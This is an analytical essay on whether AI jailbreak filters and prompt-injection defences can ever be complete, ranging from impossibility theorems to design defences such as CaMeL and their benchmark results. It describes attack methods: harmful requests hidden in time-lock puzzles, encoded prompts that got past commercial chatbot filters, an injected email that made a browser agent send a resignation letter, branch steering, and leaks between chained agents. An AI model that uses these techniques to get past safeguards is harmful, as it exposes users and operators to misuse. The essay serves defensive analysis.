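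2. If D's verdict is "virus", the program infects nothing.
3. If D's verdict is "not a virus", the program infects another program.

Either verdict is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Cohen's proof shows that no detector can classify every program correctly, so a detector that catches every virus must also block some harmless programs. The proof does not show that some virus always gets through, because a detector that flags every program misses no viruses.

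Cohen applied the same trick to attack variants. One of the paper's example viruses adds random, irrelevant statements to its code each time it copies itself, which makes it an early mutation operator. Cohen showed that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus do the same thing, because each version can run any such program on the pair and then make its answer wrong. If the answer is that they are equivalent, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If the answer is that they differ, they behave identically.

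Cohen recommended accepting some errors in practice, for example by flagging behaviour that is rare in normal use. Evans (2017) agrees in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless".

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. If the program is dangerous, the gatekeeper will find out by watching it for long enough, but no amount of watching will confirm that it is harmless.

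In general, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation of a rule like "never open the safe", but it cannot certify every program that obeys the rule. If it admits only certified programs, it will never admit a dangerous one, but it will turn away some safe ones. A longer rulebook doesn't solve this, because any sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of about n bits.

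A time limit makes the problem solvable. The gatekeeper can check the rule "do not open the safe in the first million steps" by running the program for a million steps, though no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones.

A chatbot's reply has a maximum length, so a developer can find out what a prompt will produce by running the model. Undecidability is therefore not the main obstacle to stopping jailbreaks. A filter is supposed to use much less computing power than the model, and a different proof relies on this limit.

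### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. They assume that:

- the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see its weights;
- it has to let innocent prompts through, and there are many different ones;
- time-lock puzzles exist.

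A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set number of steps, which extra computers cannot speed up. In the best-known version, the sender multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is the remainder when n divides

r^(2^t).

The solver has to square r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder each time. The sender knows p and q, so they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

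For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a t of a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, but the sender needs only a few thousand steps.

Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request so that decrypting it requires solving such a puzzle. The attacker takes a program that uses random numbers to choose the words of innocent prompts, and replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look just as random. The resulting prompt therefore reads like any other. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request, but the filter doesn't have time to do the same.

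According to the theorem, for any source of varied innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones. If such a filter blocks 1% of the innocent prompts, it will block about 1% of the attacks. The theorem's assumptions rule out blocking every prompt, which would stop the attacks.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They accept that it is contrived. An ordinary chatbot would just answer the innocent prompt. The theorem therefore shows that no fast prompt filter can make every possible model safe, which matters most to someone who has to filter a model they don't trust. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes too far when it says the results should hold for any system that relies on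 filters, because the theorem doesn't show that every model has such a weakness.

Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have often turned into real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million from an Ethereum contract by using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

The proof fails if the filter has as much computing power as the model, because the filter can then solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. They also prove versions of the theorem for much more powerful filters, but in these the model helps the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. These versions could apply to a model with a deliberate backdoor, but not to an ordinary jailbreak.

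Checking outputs also makes a large difference, because the model still has to write the answer however well the attacker hides the request, and a filter can read a plain answer without solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters covers harm that is hard to recognise. They construct a model and a definition of harm under which an answer's harmfulness depends on a puzzle hidden inside it, so even a filter with more running time than the model cannot tell harmful answers from safe ones. Their more realistic example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

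An output filter would be enough to keep the ending of a film secret, unless the attacker also got the model to disguise its answer. Red-teamers used such disguises against the first version of Anthropic's classifiers.

The main theorem also depends on factoring being hard, because a filter that could factor n quickly could take the sender's shortcut. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, warns that AI may find new algorithms that undermine assumptions of this kind. Cryptographers have built newer time-lock puzzles on a different problem that they expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

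### The same gap in commercial chatbots

In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether unmodified models have a similar weakness. They disguised harmful requests so that decoding them took more computation than a filter normally spends, but no more than the main model could manage. The attack succeeded with all 12 requests on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and with 11 of 12 on Mistral's Le Chat.

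The researchers then used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as a filter. It detected all the attacks, but took 70 times as long as a fast classifier. A filter can therefore detect the disguised attacks if it has more time than filters usually get.

This is good evidence that weak filters let some attacks through in practice, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. As Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge, their disguise was not a true time-lock puzzle, and a filter might be able to decode it quickly. They also argue that developers cannot block all encoded text, because programmers and students have good reasons to use it.

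A developer could instead send only suspicious prompts to the slow filter. Anthropic's first-stage probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. If a fast filter passed on the same share and the slow one used 70 times as much compute, the average compute per prompt would be 1 + 0.055 × 70 = 4.85 times that of the fast filter alone. The fast filter would only have to detect that a prompt might contain encoded text, not decode it. That might work against simple disguises, but in Ball and colleagues' construction the fast filter would find no sign of encoded text.

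### Networks that can produce any output

Training cannot make an output impossible if, whatever the network's weights, some input produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) investigates when this is the case. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. On the real numbers, x³ is surjective, but x² is not, because no real number has a square of −1.

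Modern language models usually wrap each part of a layer in a step called pre-layer normalisation:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

Here x is a list of numbers, LN rescales x so that it is never very large, and f is the function the network has learned. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for any continuous f.

For example, suppose x is a single number, f(LN(x)) always lies between −5 and 5, and we want the output g(x) = x + f(LN(x)) to be 100. At x = 90 the output is at most 95, and at x = 110 it is at least 105. Since g has no jumps, some x in between gives exactly 100.

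For lists of numbers, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. If y is the output we want, let

F(x) = y − f(LN(x)).

Because f(LN(x)) is bounded, F maps a large enough ball into itself. F therefore has a fixed point x, for which x = y − f(LN(x)). Rearranging gives g(x) = y.

A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so the result extends to a whole transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some components, such as standard attention, which combines information from different words, are not surjective without the wrapping. Others are "almost always" surjective, meaning the exceptions, such as setting every weight to zero, are so rare that training is extremely unlikely to produce them.

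The theorem does not require the network to be useful, because f can be anything. Even if a network is trained to refuse every request, each other possible output has some input that produces it. The theorem covers only the network itself, so a filter placed after the network can still replace a harmful output with a refusal. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore take their result as evidence that safety training alone is not enough.

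The theorem also assumes the attacker can choose any list of numbers as input. A chatbot's users can only type text, and the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. The input that the theorem proves exists may lie between these lists, so that no text produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. The result is more relevant to image generators that start from random noise, if an attacker can choose the noise.

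Even where the input exists, the proof gives no practical way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab did find one for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their input made the model's last layer produce a 38-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which the model could not have seen in training.

An attacker who makes a surjective model produce a chosen sentence already has that sentence. A photocopier is surjective in the same sense, since it can produce any page if you put that page in, but nobody can use it to learn a secret. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon usually doesn't know the text in advance. The result is more worrying when the attacker knows part of the output, because an input that forces a model to begin by agreeing to help may lead it to supply information the attacker didn't have. It is also more worrying for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which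 movement would do damage.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev makes the broadest claim, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, but the proof doesn't establish it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's paper in May 2026, and both NIST and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) presented the claim as proved.

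The paper builds on a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A string of text is complex if no short program can output it. Most long strings are complex, but Chaitin showed that a fixed proof system can prove a specific string is complex only up to a certain level of complexity.

To see why, suppose that the system could prove, for some string x, that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. We could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one like this, and outputs the string. The search might take 10,000 bits of code, plus 20 bits to write the number one million. This 10,020-bit program would output a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, so the proof cannot exist.

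Vassilev applies the same argument to prompts that an organisation's policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The guardrails cannot verify the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is one of these prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

This doesn't follow, because a guardrail can block a prompt without determining how complex it is. Suppose the film club blocks every prompt that contains the word "ending". There are infinitely many such prompts, and some are so complex that no fixed system can prove how complex they are. The filter still blocks them all, because it only has to find one word.

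If Vassilev's argument were valid, it would also prove that some prompt gets past a filter that blocks every prompt. A sound proof would need a condition like Ball and colleagues' requirement that the filter accept innocent prompts, and Vassilev's has no such condition.

A more charitable reading is that the policy forbids certain prompts and the guardrails must prove that a given prompt is one of them. The paper does mention "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy, as a statement that guardrails might have to check. But the proof uses the statement about program length instead, and never shows that the statement about prompts is unprovable.

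Guardrails also don't fit the theorem's conditions well. Zhang explains that Gödel's theorem, as strengthened by Barkley Rosser, applies to a consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that can express basic arithmetic. A classifier gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. It doesn't derive theorems, and its verdicts are sometimes wrong. It can also be set to block any prompt it cannot show to be safe, in which case the limits of proof would make it refuse some safe prompts rather than let attacks through.

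Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts the guardrails' failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem. But under the theorem, the statement they cannot verify must be true. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of verdicts could exist in principle. As Vassilev says, nobody could ever compile it, but the obstacle is the list's size rather than a logical limit.

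*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) was inspired by Vassilev's work and states the conditions more carefully. The verifier must be a formal theory that proves only true statements, can express statements about complexity, and has proofs that a computer can list. Hasan proves that such a theory can never prove that a behaviour both follows the policy and has complexity above some level.

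Here too, complexity may be the only thing the theory cannot prove. For example, it may be easy to check that a self-driving car kept a minimum distance, however complex the traffic was. So Hasan's wider conclusion, that no verifier can certify every complex behaviour that complies with a policy, doesn't follow. Even if it were true, it would mean that verifiers reject some safe behaviour, not that they accept dangerous behaviour.

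Vassilev's paper seems to have no published rebuttal. Its conclusion may still be true of today's language models, but the evidence for that is that testers keep finding jailbreaks. NIST's advice doesn't depend on the proof either. NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

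### Existence and cost

Two claims are easy to confuse:

- For every filter, some prompt gets past it.
- Some prompt gets past every filter.

Every detector can miss some virus even when no single virus escapes every detector. Cohen gave an example in 1984. A detector looks for the number 1234567 in the first line of a program, so the virus writer changes the number to 123456. The defender can then add the new number to the detector, and the writer can change it again.

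Even the first claim implies nothing about how much it costs to find an attack. Suppose that every version of a filter misses one prompt in a trillion, and that an attacker who guesses blindly pays one cent per attempt. A bypass always exists, but finding one costs $10 billion on average. If the developer replaces the filter each week with one that misses different prompts, the attacker has to start again. Only testing can show how close a real filter comes to this example.

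Ball and colleagues' theorem differs because it fixes the attacker and the model before anyone chooses the filter. The attack therefore survives every update to the filter, as long as the filter stays much faster than the model. Each new attack prompt takes little computation to make. However, the model is also chosen for the proof. A real developer can replace the model, give the filter more computing power or check the outputs.

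Defenders can also prove that no bypass exists if they limit the guarantee, as randomised smoothing does by covering only small changes to an image. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It only needs a list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. If the programs it must admit never need to open the safe, the gatekeeper can refuse any program that contains the command to open it, without predicting what any program will do.

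## AI agents restricted by design instead of by detection

Developers can protect an AI agent by limiting the actions that untrusted text can lead to, instead of trying to recognise every attack. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper protects the safe in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their tests.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that such a defence has to prevent. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. In a test, OpenAI's automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

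A filter would have to recognise the attacker's email in any wording. But setting an out-of-office reply doesn't require sending a message to the chief executive. If the system limits the agent to reading mail and setting the automatic reply before it opens the inbox, the agent can't send the resignation letter, however the attacker words the email.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

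*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model can use tools such as email, but sees only the text of the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its results under labels, which the privileged model can use to pass the results on without reading them.

An attacker can still change the results. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there.

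CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
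2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program step by step.
3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching the last email is always allowed, but sending one is allowed only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

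Separating the two models stops an attacker from adding actions to the plan, while the tags and policies prevent misuse of the actions already in it. The tag for permitted readers also protects secrets, since a policy can block a confidential document from being sent to a genuine contact who isn't allowed to read it.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks that Nasr and colleagues used. Later tests by other researchers support the claim about security but show that CaMeL makes agents much less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results for 21 tasks in the messaging program Slack.

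| Tasks and model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |

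None of the 588 completed attack runs on the banking tasks succeeded with policies on, and only 5 of 622 succeeded with policies off. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, such as a payment during a task that only summarises transactions. In two of the five successes, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model had written a program that could call whichever tool the file named.

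These figures may understate the value of the policies, which nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped less than 1% of attacks. AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL and don't adapt to it. An attacker who knew that adding actions was nearly impossible would try to change recipients and amounts instead, and only the policies protect those.

Many tasks fail under the policies because the user wants the agent to act on untrusted text. Three of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. *Language-Based Agent Control* concludes that many of the Slack tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggests asking the user to confirm them. Willison worries that people who constantly have to approve actions will start saying yes to everything.

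Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark an untrusted value as trusted when the task requires it. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the agent followed the user's instruction to pay as a file directed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Removing the agent's ability to mark values as trusted stopped this attack but also made some legitimate tasks fail.

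A looser design sacrifices less performance on ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), one model plans using short summaries of private data, and separate software checks each complete request before carrying it out. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, this reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%. However, an attacker may still influence the model's plans, so security depends more on the policy behind those checks.

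CaMeL's approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the privileged model has to write the whole plan without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the model write a program with a branch for every situation it could anticipate. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

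### Attacks that stay within the plan

If an agent's plan has branches written in advance, an attacker can try to influence which one the agent takes. A plan for using a website normally includes a step for closing a cookie notice. If an advert contains a fake notice, the model that reads the screen may click on it and open the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies can't easily prevent it, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers proposed checking the screen against the page's underlying code or a second model's reading, but they also designed attacks on both checks.

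Another weakness appears when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL's separation of models but with no policies. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The first agent read the database, and the second summarised the result and passed it to the third, which could send messages. The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted. But the third treated everything from the second as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

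A policy in the third agent might not have helped, because the attacker's address now seemed to come from that agent's user. Peters-Gill and colleagues remedy this by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, so that the values keep their tags. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. The 0.2% is another example of how little a static test may reveal about a weakness that an attacker could exploit deliberately.

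The tracking can also miss a leak. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, removes the mark if the account balance is low, and then emails an outsider if the mark is still there. For a rich customer, the program skips the removal step. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL updates a value's tag only in steps that the program runs, so it doesn't tag the mark as depending on the secret balance, and it allows the email. An attacker who can only send the user an email can't write such a program, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the email. The flaw matters more if an attacker controls that model or the original request.

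Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no formal proof of security. They give a computer-checked proof that information in their own system cannot flow where its tags forbid, except for what the program explicitly marks as trusted and what someone could infer from whether the program finishes.

### What *Composable Trust* proves and what it measures

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proves a narrower limit, on who can authorise an action. The system ranks its inputs by source, with the operator's instructions first, followed by the user's request, documents and web pages. An input's rank depends on the channel it arrives through, regardless of what is written in it.

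If we number the ranks from 4 (highest) to 1, anything the system derives from several inputs gets the lowest of their numbers. A summary based on the operator's instructions and a web page gets min(4, 1) = 1. Adding inputs can't raise the minimum, so an attacker can't gain authority by passing text through extra steps. A monitor, which is ordinary software, takes the task from the highest-ranked input and permits an action only if the inputs controlling that action rank high enough.

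Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations up to a certain size and found none in which a lower-ranked input changed the task or authorised an action. The rule about minimums extends the result to larger configurations. The proof holds even if the language model is malicious, because the monitor never relies on the model's judgement.

The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. To protect the model's answers, the system first has the model rewrite each lower-ranked input as plain statements without commands. It then labels each input with its rank and has the model answer. This process tries to remove an attack and keep the legitimate content around it, whereas a filter would block the whole input.

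| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked text can't change the task or authorise an action | Proof, assuming correct ranks and software | No exceptions, and none of 12 adaptive attempts succeeded |
| The answer doesn't follow injected instructions | Static test | 94% of attacks stopped, against 27% without the defence |
| The same | Adaptive test | 87% of attacks stopped |
| Ordinary tasks still work | Test on 30 tasks | 73% done well, against 77% without the defence |

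The 12 attempts add little to the proof. The monitor doesn't check wording, so no wording could have succeeded unless the software had a bug. The 87% comes from only 30 scenarios, and the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 95%. The attacker also had a search budget of 10, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search could make up to 800 queries, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better.

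The system also relies on text having the correct rank. If a user pastes a hostile email into a request, the email gets the user's rank. Shkolnikov describes a version that gives pasted text a separate, lower rank, but the tested system didn't do this.

### Restricting actions and restricting answers

In one of Shkolnikov's tests, the operator asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters, but the system followed an injected instruction to write a haiku. The proof still held because the system took no unauthorised action. It would also have held if the attacker had inserted false medical advice.

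In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use another design. It lets untrusted text influence the agent but checks every program the agent writes before running it. Garby and colleagues report that only one of 1,926 attacks on this design succeeded. In that case, the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's text to the user word for word, which no rule about payments or emails would have prevented.

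When an agent takes an action such as a bank transfer, software can check the recipient and amount against a rule. Whether a written answer is harmful depends on its meaning, so a person or another model has to judge it, and an attacker may be able to fool either.

These designs are even less suited to stopping jailbreaks. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The attacker also has what they wanted as soon as the model answers, so there is no later action to block. The film club could still protect its endings by design if it used a model that had never seen them and kept them out of its database. But a developer can't withhold dangerous chemistry this way if the model learned it in training, so Anthropic needs classifiers that judge the text.

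### How a policy creates new variants

When a defence doesn't depend on an attack's wording, an attacker can look for harmful actions that the policy allows. If an assistant may email anyone in the user's address book, the attacker can try to get into the address book. Ma and Schmid warn that a policy may be too coarse and permit an action with the wrong person or file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL doesn't rule out harmful combinations of permitted steps.

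Combinations of tools are hard to cover with policies because there are so many. A company whose agent has 20 tools can write and review a policy for each one, but there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered sequences of two different tools and 380 × 18 = 6,840 of three.

CaMeL's policies check one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. No check on a single action can enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by failing to act. CaMeLoT therefore checks every path through the program before running it, though only against rules that someone has thought to specify. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the privileged model and requests a new plan.

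In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed policy can be right in every case. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. A policy that accepts such claims will allow some fraudulent refunds, and one that ignores them will block genuine refunds. When the researchers searched for false claims of this kind, they succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of static attacks.

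The argument is informal and assumes that the agent can't check the claim. If the company records approvals in a database that outsiders can't change, the policy can require an entry there. This requirement stops the attack however the email is worded, like the repairs Anderson described that remove a whole class of bugs. The attacker then has to tamper with the database or find another permitted action.

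### Use in products

Neither OpenAI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a complete solution to prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. OpenAI protects its Atlas browser partly by training the agent against new attacks that its automated attacker finds, and partly by asking users to confirm important actions.

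The same month, David C gave the NCSC's technical explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that should contain only data. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary software and giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it reads, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

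These statements don't contradict CaMeL's results. CaMeL's quarantined model can still be fooled, and the design only limits what happens next.

*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a simple, optional restriction of this kind, which OpenAI released to organisations in February and to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off features such as Agent Mode and file downloads, so an attacker has fewer ways to extract private data through an injection. Unlike CaMeL, which would check where each value came from, it mostly removes the tools.

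OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode. It also warns, on a help page that Willison (2026) quotes, that an injection can still make an answer less accurate. Willison infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found serious vulnerabilities in other agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They attacked the agents by planting false data rather than instructions, and concluded that current agents don't isolate trusted data from untrusted data.

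The loss of usefulness may explain why developers haven't gone further. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a set of restricted designs whose inventors say they deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", which is the ability companies promote when they sell general-purpose agents. A business that only needs an agent to sort invoices would lose much less.
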